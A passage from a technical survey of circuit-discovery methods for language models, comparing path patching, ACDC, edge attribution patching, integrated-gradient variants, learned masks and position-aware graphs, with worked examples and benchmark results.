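AUE compares outputs one example at a time. Wang and colleagues instead compared averages, and found that the mean logit difference of their IOI circuit is within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues object that errors in opposite directions cancel in such a comparison. Their own score can mislead when $\delta$ is a difference in loss. If the model is usually right and confident, corrupting everything produces a very large loss, so even a poor hypothesis scores nearly 100% explained.

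A hypothesis can also score well while omitting components the model uses. If five identical components decide an output by majority vote, any three of them produce the right output whatever the other two do, so a hypothesis that includes only three has an AUE of zero. Wang and colleagues looked for such omissions by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model. Random removals revealed little, but a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's logit difference differ from the model's by up to 3.09.

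### Why hypotheses name groups of paths

Consider a model of GPT-2 small's size. In each layer, a path either skips the attention layer or goes through one of 12 heads, which makes 13 options, and then it either skips the MLP or goes through it. That gives 26 options per layer and

$$26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$$

paths through the twelve layers, compared with 32,491 edges in the usual component graph. Testing a million paths per second would take about 3,000 years. If we also distinguish between entering a head through its query, its key and its value, there are 74 options per layer and about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ paths, and giving each token position its own nodes multiplies the number again.

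Researchers can't list the important paths one by one, so they describe them by a rule, such as "every path through this head". Each of Wang and colleagues' experiments uses such a rule, corrupting all the paths from a given sender to a given receiver with only MLPs in between. The software doesn't need to build the tree either, because most of the tree's branches repeat the same computation on the same input.

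Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used groups like these on GPT-2 small with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which the model tends to complete with a somewhat larger number. They corrupted all paths through one head at a time by swapping in a different number, then added heads to a hypothesis in order of effect. A hypothesis with only heads 9.1 and 8.8 recovered 72.8% of the effect, and one with eight heads recovered 98.0%.

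These figures reflect only what varies between the prompts. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 seem to help the model recognise that a number is present. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5%, whereas patching in another number left it at 88.0%. Path patching excluded head 5.6 because every corrupted prompt also contained a number.

### A test of the induction story

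Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' main experiment concerns induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer marks each position with the identity of the token before it. An induction head in a later layer, at the second "N", then attends to the position marked "preceded by N" and copies the token there, "athan".

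The experimenters examined a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Attention patterns pointed to head 0.0 as a previous-token head and to heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They turned the story into three claims about what the induction heads read:

- Values come directly from the token at the position that the head copies, without passing through the first layer.
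- Queries come directly from the current token in the same way.
- Keys come only through the previous-token head.

Each claim restricts one input of the two induction heads, and a combined hypothesis restricts all three. Paths that avoid the induction heads keep the clean text. The measure is the absolute change in next-token loss over the first 300 tokens of 100,000 held-out texts. A score of 0% means the hypothesis changes the loss as much as corrupting every path through the induction heads does, an average of 0.702 per token.

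| Restricted input | Proportion explained, first version | After positional refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The refinement came from looking at attention patterns. Several first-layer heads put much of their weight on their own position, so much of their output is just a transformed copy of the token there. An induction head can therefore read the current token through these heads as well as through the skip connection. The refined hypotheses add the eight paths from the relevant token through the first-layer heads. For the keys, the relevant token is the preceding one, and the hypothesis also drops everything earlier.

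The first combined score was 28.2%, so the textbook account leaves out most of what these two heads do on ordinary web text. The heads may still perform induction. Part of the missing effect came from the same information arriving by other routes, as the jump to 48.6% shows. Another part came from longer matches, since letting the queries and keys depend on three recent tokens raised the combined score to 55.2%.

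Head 1.5 also does more than induction. It seems to copy earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, such as names, whether or not the preceding word matches. The three-token hypothesis left 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and 54% on uncommon tokens that had merely occurred before. When the experimenters let the head's keys also depend on the token at their own position, the combined score reached 73.5%.

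Every low score led to a specific and plausible correction, which is arguably a success for the method. But people found the corrections by inspecting attention patterns and individual examples, and they scored the corrections on the same data that had suggested them. The final hypothesis still leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained in a model with only 16 heads.

### Rewriting the graph changes what one can claim

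The positional refinement needs separate nodes for separate tokens, so it can't be stated in a graph that treats a head's outputs at all positions as one array. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several such ways to rewrite the graph that don't change the model's output on any input. One can divide an attention layer into heads, a sequence into positions, or an activation into two parts, either its projection onto a subspace and the remainder or its mean and the deviation from the mean.

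Suppose a head's output is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (−1, 3) on the corrupted one. If the head is a single node, a path can carry only one of these two vectors. If we split the output into its two coordinates, an experiment can also produce (2, 3) or (−1, 1), which lets us test the claim that only the first coordinate matters. The single-node graph cannot express this claim, although both graphs compute the same function.

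Rewriting the graph can also determine part of the result regardless of the data. If a rewrite makes the mean of an activation its own node, that node is constant, so it has the same value in the clean and corrupted runs and patching it has no effect. Path patching therefore counts the mean as unimportant, even if later components would fail without it.

Because all unimportant paths share one corrupted input, an unimportant node stays unimportant when the graph is rewritten to split it into pieces, as long as all the pieces are corrupted together. But a piece may look important when it is corrupted alone. For example, a component whose output is always zero can be written as the sum of $g(x)$ and $-g(x)$, and either piece may look important by itself. The number of paths in a hypothesis therefore can't be used to compare simplicity across different graphs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*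 (2026) treats the definition of the graph as one of the choices that a discovered circuit depends on.

### What the method requires

The general form of path patching does not need additive inputs, one of the five graph conditions. It recomputes each node from the values that arrive along its paths, so the node can combine its inputs in any way. For the gated input in the previous section, it correctly computes 0 × 3 = 0, where the patch formula gave 4. Additive skip connections still matter because they create the short paths that make a simple hypothesis possible.

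Path patching still requires fixed wiring, because the expanded formula must have the same terms for both inputs. If a router chooses between two MLPs, the graph must contain the router and both MLPs. The two runs must also match, but how closely the texts must correspond depends on the claim. In the induction experiment, the corrupted text was a random passage of the same length, which is enough to test whether a path can be ignored altogether. Hanna, Liu and Variengien wanted to isolate the start year, and for this kind of test they recommend prompts that differ in only one or two tokens.

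Each node is used once in the graph the experimenter starts with. Treeification then makes one copy of each component for every route from it to the output, and each copy may receive a different mixture of inputs. The procedure is not specific to heads or MLPs, so it works on any acyclic graph, including one drawn for a state-space model such as Mamba. The graph must be acyclic because a path could otherwise go around a cycle any number of times before reaching the output, and the copying would never end.

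## ACDC and edge attribution patching: removing and scoring edges

Path patching tests a hypothesis a researcher has already formed, while ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) searches for one. ACDC starts with the whole component graph, tries to remove each edge in turn, and returns whatever is left. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

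### ACDC step by step

ACDC takes a graph $G$, a set of clean prompts each paired with a corrupted one, and a positive threshold $\tau$. Conmy and colleagues first run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every component's output. The search then has six steps.

1. Let the circuit $H$ be the whole graph $G$.
2. Sort the nodes so that every sender comes before its receivers, then reverse the list. The output node now comes first and the embedding last.
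3. Take the next node $v$ from the list and go through the nodes that send to it, one by one.
4. For each sender $w$, remove the edge from $w$ to $v$ on trial, so that $v$ receives the saved corrupted output of $w$ instead of the current one. Call the resulting circuit $H_{\text{new}}$.
5. If the removal passes the test below, make it permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
6. After the last node, return $H$.

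The test in step 5 is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)$ is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the circuit, averaged over the prompts.

The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total rise. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.40. ACDC removes an edge that raises this to 0.44, and may then remove another that raises it to 0.48. A thousand removals that each add 0.001 would all pass, and together they would add 1. Descriptions of ACDC are sometimes unclear on this point. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes the rule as keeping the measure within a tolerance of the full model's value, which would cap the total rise.

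Step 2 needs an acyclic graph, because no such order exists for the nodes on a cycle. ACDC works backwards from the output so that, by the time it reaches a node, it has already kept or removed each of that node's outgoing edges. If it removed them all, the node's inputs can no longer affect the output. Removing any incoming edge then leaves the divergence unchanged, so ACDC removes all of those too. On a cycle, each node is both upstream and downstream of the others, so ACDC would have to test a node's incoming edges before it had finished testing the outgoing ones.

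The sort doesn't determine the order in which to test a node's senders. Conmy and colleagues go from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. For induction in a two-layer model, they got better results by taking the heads of each layer in the opposite order. Each removal changes the circuit in which ACDC tests the next edge, so the same edge can pass if tested early and fail if tested later.

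### What ACDC recovers

For the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, which cover all five types of component in the circuit that people had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. The run used the task's own measure, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, instead of the KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585.

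For IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 on the KL divergence gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 gave a larger circuit with 443 edges, which included heads that work against the right answer but also some that the earlier study had not reported.

The docstring task shows the threshold's effect more clearly. The model has four layers of attention heads, no MLPs and 1,377 edges. With $\tau = 0.095$, ACDC kept 34 edges and the KL divergence from the full model was 1.2. With $\tau = 0.005$, it kept 258 edges and the divergence was 0.33. The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the hand-made one, which has 37 edges. Its mean logit difference is −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average a wrong variable name gets a higher logit than the correct one. The hand-made circuit's mean is also negative, at −1.6,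 so a circuit found by ACDC can closely match one found by hand even when neither does the task by itself.

Conmy and colleagues nevertheless use hand-found circuits as the standard for comparing methods, and they acknowledge that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones. They vary the threshold and plot the share of the circuit's edges a method recovers against the share of other edges it wrongly includes. The area under this curve is the AUC. They run the same comparison on their two tiny transformers with known algorithms, which were built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program computes the proportion of "x" tokens so far, and the other reverses a list.

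| Task | ACDC's AUC with corrupted values | With zeros |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Compiled model, proportion | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled model, list reversal | 0.200 | 1.000 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it did perfectly on the two compiled models but worse on the three language tasks. The corrupted prompts for the compiled models were other inputs to the same program, and two such inputs may share many values. Patching a shared value changes nothing, which may partly explain why ACDC failed on these models when it used activations from corrupted prompts. The right answer is known for the compiled models, but the replacement value that works better on them does badly on real language models, so they are a poor guide to how well ACDC works there.

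### Edge attribution patching

To know the effect of patching an edge exactly, one has to run the model with the edge patched. EAP estimates the effect from the slope of the measure at the clean run. Let $L$ be the measure, such as the logit difference, let $e$ be the value on an edge in the clean run, and let $e'$ be its value in the corrupted run. A first-order Taylor expansion around $e$ gives

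$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e' - e)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

The second term is the edge's attribution score. Syed and colleagues average it over pairs of prompts, rank the edges by its absolute value and keep the top $k$.

The method needs a run on the clean prompt, a run on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. A single backward pass is enough because a receiver's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Raising any one of these terms by a small amount has the same effect as raising the whole input by that amount, so all the edges into a receiver share one gradient. In the notation of the component graph, the score of the edge from $i$ to $j$ is

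$$s_{ij} = (o'_i - o_i)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_j}.$$

Suppose an MLP reads the outputs of heads A and B, which are (2, 1) and (0, −1) on the clean prompt. On the corrupted prompt, the outputs are (−1, 1) and (0, 0). If the gradient of the logit difference at the MLP's input is (0.5, 2), the score for A's edge to the MLP is (−3, 0) · (0.5, 2) = −1.5, and the score for B's edge is (0, 1) · (0.5, 2) = 2. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiver inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the output). Each of its 32,491 edge scores is the dot product of one of the 157 output differences and one of the 445 gradients.

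The shortcut depends on additive inputs. In the earlier gated input, a gate value of 2 multiplies a signal of 3, and the gate's corrupted value is 0. If the output equals this input, the shared gradient is 1, and EAP gives the gate's edge a score of (0 − 2) × 1 = −2. But setting the gate to 0 lowers the output by 6. The correct slope is 3 for the gate (the signal's value) and 2 for the signal (the gate's value). Computing these slopes requires treating the gate and the signal as separate inputs and taking a gradient for each.

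EAP can't use the KL divergence, the measure that Conmy and colleagues recommend. The divergence compares the patched model with the full model, so it is zero at the clean run. Zero is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero, and every edge gets a score of zero however much damage patching it would do. Similarly, the function $d^2$ has zero slope at $d = 0$, even though it rises to 1 at $d = 1$. ACDC avoids this problem because it measures the divergence after patching the edge. Syed and colleagues use the logit difference and similar measures for EAP instead.

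EAP's estimates can be poor even with a suitable measure. Syed and colleagues patched every edge of the docstring model and compared the measured effects with EAP's scores. The scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they read as EAP overstating effects by about a factor of two. When they gradually moved the value on one of the worst edges from clean to corrupted, the logit difference rose more and more slowly, so the initial slope gave too high an estimate. The outliers they examined all begin at the embedding. They suspect that a mixture of two words' embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

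EAP nevertheless recovered circuits found by hand well. It had the highest AUC on two of the three language tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the third. Keeping the top $k$ edges requires only a good ranking, and a ranking can be good even when the scores have large errors. Syed and colleagues also tried running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. This combination did better than EAP alone on the docstring task, and they recommend it for future work.

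### What a search costs

ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of trials equals the number of edges. A graph with $n$ nodes in a fixed order has at most $n(n-1)/2$ edges, so the number of trials grows roughly as the square of the number of nodes. For example, if GPT-2 small had 24 layers instead of 12, it would have 134,245 edges, about four times as many. Syed and colleagues mistakenly write that the number of forward passes in ACDC grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

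The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of edges. Each edge is either in or out, which gives $2^{32{,}491}$ candidates for GPT-2 small. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, notes that finding a minimal circuit is intractable, so all practical methods approximate it. ACDC approximates it by never reconsidering an edge after removing it.

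Quadratic scaling still requires a lot of computation. Sun counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, and ACDC needs a forward pass over the whole set of prompts for each edge. On GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues' main IOI run took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU, but it treated each head as a single node without separate queries, keys and values. Their larger experiments, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, sometimes took several hours. EAP needs the same three passes for each pair of prompts in either model, though each pass takes longer in the larger one.

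### Integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues address the zero-gradient problem with integrated gradients, a technique from work on which parts of an input a network relies on. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. With $x$ and $x'$ as the clean and corrupted embeddings and $Z$ as the number of points, the score is

$$s_{ij} = (o'_i - o_i)\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_j}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{Z}(x - x')}.$$

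The last point is the clean input, where the slope of the KL divergence is zero. The slope is usually nonzero at the other points, so EAP-IG can use the KL divergence. Each point requires its own set of passes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses five points. It calls this version EAP-IG-inputs. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, moves the activations inside the model instead of the embeddings and takes longer by a factor equal to the number of layers.

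The intermediate inputs are mixtures of embeddings, the kind of input that Syed and colleagues found troublesome. EAP-IG averages over these inputs, so it depends less on any single one, but most of them never occur when the model is used normally.

### When either input is enough

A small example separates the methods. Let a node receive two values, $a$ and $b$, and let the model's output be

$$\min(1,\; a + b).$$

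Both values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The output stays at 1 if either edge carries its clean value, and falls to 0 only if both carry corrupted values.

Suppose ACDC measures the change in output and $\tau$ is 0.1. If it tests $a$ first, the output is still min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so ACDC removes the edge. When it then tests $b$, the output becomes min(1, 0 + 0) = 0, so ACDC puts that edge back. If it tests $b$ first, it keeps $a$ instead. In both cases the circuit contains one edge and reproduces the output, and which edge remains depends only on the order of testing.

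EAP gives both edges a score of zero. At the clean point $a + b$ is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either value has no effect. The linear estimate is correct for each edge alone, since patching only that edge does nothing. But neither patch shows what happens when both edges are missing, so exact patching of one edge at a time would fail in the same way.

EAP-IG moves both values together from 0 to 1. With $a = b = t$, the output is min(1, 2$t$). The slope with respect to each value is 1 while $t$ is below 0.5 and 0 above it, so the exact average is 0.5 and each edge scores (0 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.5. With five points, at $t$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the average slope is 2/5 and each edge scores −0.4. EAP-IG therefore finds both edges. If we moved $a$ alone and left $b$ at 1, the slope would be zero throughout and the score would again be zero.

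Conmy and colleagues built this example into a real transformer with one layer, two heads and an MLP that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs of 0 or 1, this equals $\min(1, x + y)$. ACDC recovered one of the two heads, while a method that ranks components by gradients recovered neither.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar effect in trained models. The researchers ran ACDC three times in each of five conditions on five Pythia models, using prompts such as "A B C D … A B C", after which the model should predict "D". Repeated runs in the same condition kept different edges, but the resulting circuits performed the same computation as far as the tests could show. The paper attributes this to greedy pruning, which keeps some redundant edges and removes others, so small differences in the prompts can change which ones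 remain. It recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. An edge missing from an ACDC circuit may therefore be unimportant, or it may be interchangeable with an edge that ACDC kept.

### Learned masks

Another family of methods finds a circuit by training. The model's weights stay fixed, and each $c_{ij}$ in the patch formula, until now either 0 or 1, becomes a mask value that can lie anywhere in between, so the receiver reads a blend of the clean and corrupted outputs. Gradient descent then adjusts all the mask values together to minimise a sum such as

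$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_c) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} c_{ij},$$

where $H_c$ is the model with the mask applied and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping an edge. At the end, rounding turns the mask into a list of edges. The KL divergence causes no lasting difficulty here, although its gradient is zero when all mask values are 1. The second term pushes the values down, and the divergence then has a slope.

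Subnetwork Probing, an early mask-learning method, masks whole components, while Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) masks individual edges. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), Edge Pruning draws its mask values from a Hard-Concrete distribution, which often gives exactly 0 or 1 but still allows gradient descent. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* introduces another method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS). *CircuitKIT* includes IBCircuit, which learns a soft mask over components.

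Masks take combinations of edges into account, but they don't remove the ambiguity in the redundancy example. With masks $c_a$ and $c_b$, the output is min(1, $c_a + c_b$). If the loss is the shortfall from 1 plus $\lambda(c_a + c_b)$, with $\lambda$ below 1, then every pair that adds up to 1 minimizes it, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.4). Rounding the last pair keeps only $a$, so the choice again depends on something other than the edges' roles, here the starting values and the training path.

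Training can also find circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues shuffled some of a model's weights so that it could no longer perform induction, then searched for a subgraph that matched the original model. Subnetwork Probing still made progress with zeros as replacement values, and to some extent with corrupted ones. The researchers take this as a sign that Subnetwork Probing is somewhat more prone than ACDC to this error.

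### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Mueller and colleagues test circuit discovery on IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models of up to eight billion parameters. For a circuit $C$, the full model $N$ and a model $\varnothing$ with every edge patched, they define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over these sizes, so 0 is the best score.

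*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the same benchmark. The table below combines CMD scores from both papers for the three settings where all these methods have results. Qwen-2.5 refers to the 0.5-billion-parameter version.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
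| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Ensemble of EAP variants and a learned mask | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG with stable edges only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Nearly every method does equally well on IOI in GPT-2 small, the most-studied task in the most-studied model, so it no longer distinguishes them. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs performed best on average across all settings. They didn't test ACDC, so their benchmark includes no direct comparison with it.

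The scores for exact patching are surprising, since EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures the effect of each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The redundancy example is an extreme case of the second problem.

The ranking changes when the true circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform IOI with a prescribed circuit and measured by AUC how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, UGS 0.74, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. A method's score can also vary widely between tasks in the same model. In Llama-3.1, EAP had a CMD of 0.01 on IOI and 0.18 on the harder science questions, where 0.18 was the best result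 of any method.

The stable-edges entry in the competition addresses a weakness of averaging. An edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others. The team recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the prompts, dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, and controlled the share of positive edges in the circuit. This did well in most settings, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. The ensemble averages three versions of EAP and a learned mask that starts from EAP-IG's scores. It did best on a second measure, which rewards circuits for performing the task well even if they outperform the full model. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, but they did not compare running times.

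Work from 2026 has mainly tried to improve the gradient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in EAP and EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which uses different rules for passing credit back through the network, and reports good results on the benchmark for Llama-3.1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to account for how the slope changes near the clean point. This should help where the measure curves, as the KL divergence does, but not with min(1, $a + b$), which is flat around the clean point.

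### Which graph conditions the methods use

The automated methods make more use of the graph than path patching does, and they rely on each condition at a particular step.

| Condition | ACDC | EAP and EAP-IG | Learned masks | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic order | Sorting the nodes and running each trial | Running the forward and backward passes | Running the masked model | No valid sort exists, and a component may need an input that the model has not yet computed |
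| One use per node | Saving one corrupted output per sender and testing each edge once | Multiplying one difference by one gradient | Giving each edge one mask value | A single decision or score covers several runs of a component, even if only one of them matters |
| Additive inputs | Swapping one term of the receiver's input | Sharing the receiver's gradient among its incoming edges | Blending each term with its corrupted counterpart | The patched input may match no combination of sender values, and EAP uses the wrong slope |
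| Fixed wiring | Making one decision per edge for all prompts | Averaging an edge's score over prompts | Training one mask for all prompts | Some edges have no value in one of the runs, and gradients miss the effect of a switch to another route |
| Matching runs | Inserting saved corrupted outputs | Subtracting clean outputs from corrupted ones | Blending clean and corrupted outputs | The measured effect includes differences between misaligned words |

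## The same transformer drawn as different graphs

In the four-layer model that completes Python docstrings, head 1.4 does two jobs at different token positions. Heimersheim and Janiak, who worked out the docstring circuit by hand, could tell the jobs apart because they looked at the head's output at each position separately. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a graph in which a head's nodes cover the whole prompt. ACDC found head 1.4, but its output doesn't show that the head has two jobs. Changing the threshold would not help, because ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions together.

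The docstring model is an ordinary transformer, and both graphs represent it correctly. Circuits can therefore differ even where the graph is well defined. We need to know how large these differences are before attributing them to loops, recurrence or other unusual designs.

Conmy and colleagues left positions out to save time, since docstring prompts are long. They did split the graph by position for prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", which GPT-2 small should continue with "she". Five of the tokens got their own nodes, and the rest shared nodes. The node with the most incoming edges was MLP 7 at the word "is", which has no gender of its own. A graph without positions could have shown that MLP 7 matters, but not at which token.

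### Splitting the graph by position

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* gives every component a separate node at each token position. Attention then needs edges that cross positions, because a head at position $t$ reads a query from its own position and a key and a value from every position up to $t$. To score one of these edges, the method swaps a single query, key or value for its corrupted counterpart and recomputes the head's output exactly. It then multiplies the change by a gradient, as EAP does:

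$$s = (h'_t - h_t)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t},$$

where $h_t$ is the head's clean output at position $t$ and $h'_t$ its output after the swap.

The exact step matters because these new inputs are not additive. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions, whose values are 4 and 2, so that its output is 3. If a corrupted key lowers the first weight to 0.2, the softmax raises the second to 0.8, and the output becomes 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4. The second position now contributes 1.6 instead of 1, even though it was not patched. The finer graph shows this interaction, which the usual component graph keeps inside the head.

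Ignoring positions distorts edge scores in two ways. If an edge scores +5 at one position and −5 at another, its scores add up to zero and it appears unimportant. An edge that scores 1 at each of 15 positions also outranks one that scores 10 at a single position. For IOI in GPT-2 small, allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, and adding up scores over positions instead of taking the largest one changed 17.5%. Changing only the sample of prompts changed fewer than 4%.

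Averaging a position's score over many prompts makes sense only if that position has the same role in all of them. The paper handles prompts of different lengths with a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. For example, "war" in one greater-than prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the span "subject". The method adds the scores of all token-level edges between two spans, averages these sums over prompts and selects a circuit among the spans. To test the circuit on a prompt, it replaces each selected edge with all the token-level edges it covers.

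Choosing a schema is therefore another way of choosing a graph. When a language model wrote a schema for the greater-than task, it put all four digits of the start year in one span, which made small circuits less faithful. When its input also included which tokens mattered most to GPT-2 small, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did. A schema also fixes the order of spans, so IOI sentences that name the indirect object first need a different schema from those that name it second, unless both names share a span.

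When the graph distinguishes token positions, GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on an average IOI prompt, roughly 18 times the usual number, and Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million. A gradient method is the practical choice for graphs of this size.

The positional circuits were more faithful for their size on all three tasks in the paper, measured mainly by how often the circuit's most likely next token matched the full model's. On greater-than, they reached similar faithfulness with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". Some advantage is built in, because keeping an edge in the position-free graph means keeping it at every position. Every position-free circuit therefore also exists in the positional graph, so an ideal search there could never do worse. But the size of the gain implies that most edges matter at only a few positions.

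Adding edges does not always bring a circuit's behavior steadily closer to the model's. One test of gender bias used only prompts where Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped, wrong answer. Some small circuits often gave the right answer, but the bias returned as the circuits grew.

### Coarser and finer units

Li and Subramani varied the size of the units. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores as that example's circuit, then defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. With heads and MLPs as the units and EAP-IG as the scoring method, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit, compared with 3.9% for single neurons.

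Neuron circuits, however, were more task-specific than circuits of heads and MLPs. Knocking out a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than knocking out another task's, compared with a difference of 0.7 points for heads and MLPs.

The size and composition of the circuits explain part of this contrast. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLPs, so an example's circuit has about 23 components. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Such a circuit must include most of the model's MLPs, whatever the task. Two tasks might still use the same MLPs through different edges, which a comparison of nodes can't detect. Addition was the only task with strongly specific components. Removing the components that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the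 other tasks.

Treating a circuit as a set of nodes also changes how faithful it appears. Suppose a circuit keeps the edge from head A to an MLP but drops A's edges to everything else. A strict test sends A's clean output only to that MLP. A looser test, common in earlier work, sends it to every component that reads A's output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the looser test raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points on the same circuits.

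Studies of ordinary transformers differ in which graph they treat as standard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts 11,467 edges in Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small. This is exactly the count for a graph with parallel layers and one input per head. Separate query, key and value inputs would roughly triple it.

### Changing the prompts

A circuit also depends on the prompts, even when the task and the graph stay fixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on its copying task by sorting tokens into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data and adding a control condition that mixes the bands. It ran ACDC repeatedly in each condition, with freshly sampled tokens for each run, and produced 75 circuits in all.

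Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits from the same token-frequency band had an average overlap of 0.795 in Pythia-70M, the smallest model, and 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B, the largest. For circuits from different bands, the averages were 0.763 and 0.366. Token frequency therefore had a small effect, and most of the difference between circuits appeared even when their prompts came from the same band.

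To check whether the circuits nevertheless perform the same computation, the researchers started with the edges common to all five bands and added edges that ACDC had selected for only one band. These added edges raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised edges would have helped mainly with their own band. Internal representations from different bands were also interchangeable when the researchers swapped them. Edges shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model larger than Pythia-70M.

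A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and recall a memorised pair when given another. In the six models where direct knockouts had confirmed that the two rules rely on different components, the same tests detected the difference.

But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. The paper attributes this gap to the rare-token circuits being larger, with more edges. The graph does not separate token positions, so the study could have missed specialisation like that found in head 1.4.

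EAP is also sensitive to irrelevant details of the prompts. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the names in IOI prompts, which should make no difference to how the model solves the task. EAP selected different edges, and the overlap between the selections fell as the number of edges kept increased.

### Changing only the search

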